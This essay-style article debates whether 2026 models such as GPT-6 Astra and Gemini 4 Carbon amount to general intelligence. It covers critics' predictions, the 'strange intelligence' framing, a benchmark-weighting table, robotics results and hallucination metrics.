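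LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He has long thought that a system must learn how the world works from something richer than text, such as video, and plan with what it has learned. The limits of text-trained robots support this view. Astra's results do not directly refute it, because they came from more than text, but they make it less plausible that the current approach must stop well short of human ability.

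Expansión reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, also disputed in September that Astra was AGI. Marcus has argued for many years that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training data and need to work with explicit symbols and rules. Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3 partly supports him, because it did much of its work by writing symbolic notes and, in one setup, programs. But it also counts against him, because a neural network invented those notes and programs itself, so nobody had to build the symbols in.

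### Strange intelligence

Several of these disputes assume that every system can be placed on a line from narrow, through human-level, to superhuman. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, tried to place Claude Fable 5.2 on this line by calling it "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", according to thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to use such a line at all.

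By their definition, a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. Expressing that as a single number requires listing the goals and environments and deciding how much each counts, and they see no non-arbitrary way to do this. Scores published in November illustrate the difficulty.

| Model | Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | Science (Terminal-Bench-Science) | Business (AutomationBench) | Average, equal weights | Average if business counts for one fifth |
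|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 68.1% | 41.4% | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 60.0% | 61.2% |

Carbon is ahead if all three tests count equally, but Astra is ahead if the business test counts for one fifth and the other two count for two fifths each. Neither choice of weights is obviously right.

If intelligence were a single scale, a system would have to reach human level before it became superhuman. Without such a scale, a system could become better than people at most things and never have a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence with a nonhuman pattern "strange intelligence", as opposed to the familiar kind. They point out that people would also look strange from a nonhuman perspective, since we cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

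The proposal doesn't make all comparisons arbitrary. Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra at both coding and business workflows, so it ranks higher on those two tests however they are weighted. Deep Blue would beat Astra at chess, but no sensible weighting would make Deep Blue more general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

Their view is about performance and leaves open how a system acquired its abilities. It fits the 2026 models better than either "AGI has arrived" or "these are just narrow systems". Astra can be excellent at research mathematics and only a decent club player at chess, and both results can be correct. The drawback is that if neither a strange failure nor a strange success is strong evidence, it is hard to say what would show that a system lacks general intelligence. A critic would have to find failures across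 many kinds of task, which takes far more work than finding one odd mistake.

### Predictions that have failed and predictions that have not

Fjelland predicted that computers would be unable to handle cause and effect because they cannot intervene in the world. Astra intervened, at least in small artificial worlds, and worked out their rules from what happened. This does not refute his general conclusion about human-like intelligence, but it removes one of his main reasons for it.

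There is also evidence against the prediction that language models would remain useless for physical tasks. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. Anthropic says it never explicitly trained the model for some of the robotics tasks the model can do. But RoboDojo didn't use a physical robot, and the model still fell well short of a perfect score.

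Critics who predicted that language models would keep making things up have been right so far. Artificial Analysis tests this with factual questions, on a scale from −100 to +100. Originally, a model gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and got nothing for declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in early November, at only 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A model could get 54 by answering 70% of the questions correctly and 16% wrongly and declining the rest.

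Franzen reports that Carbon nevertheless had a higher hallucination rate than Google's previous model, Argon. Both reports can be true, because Artificial Analysis has defined that rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. In the example, the rate would be 16 out of 30, or 53%. A model that answered 60% correctly and 12% wrongly would score only 48, but its hallucination rate would be 12 out of 40, or 30%. A model can therefore answer more questions correctly and still be less likely to decline the ones it can't answer.

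The 2026 models cannot settle Browning and LeCun's prediction that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. To test it, someone would have to train a model as large as Astra on text alone, without images, rewards or tools. The leading companies have little reason to do so, because the later stages of training make their models useful.
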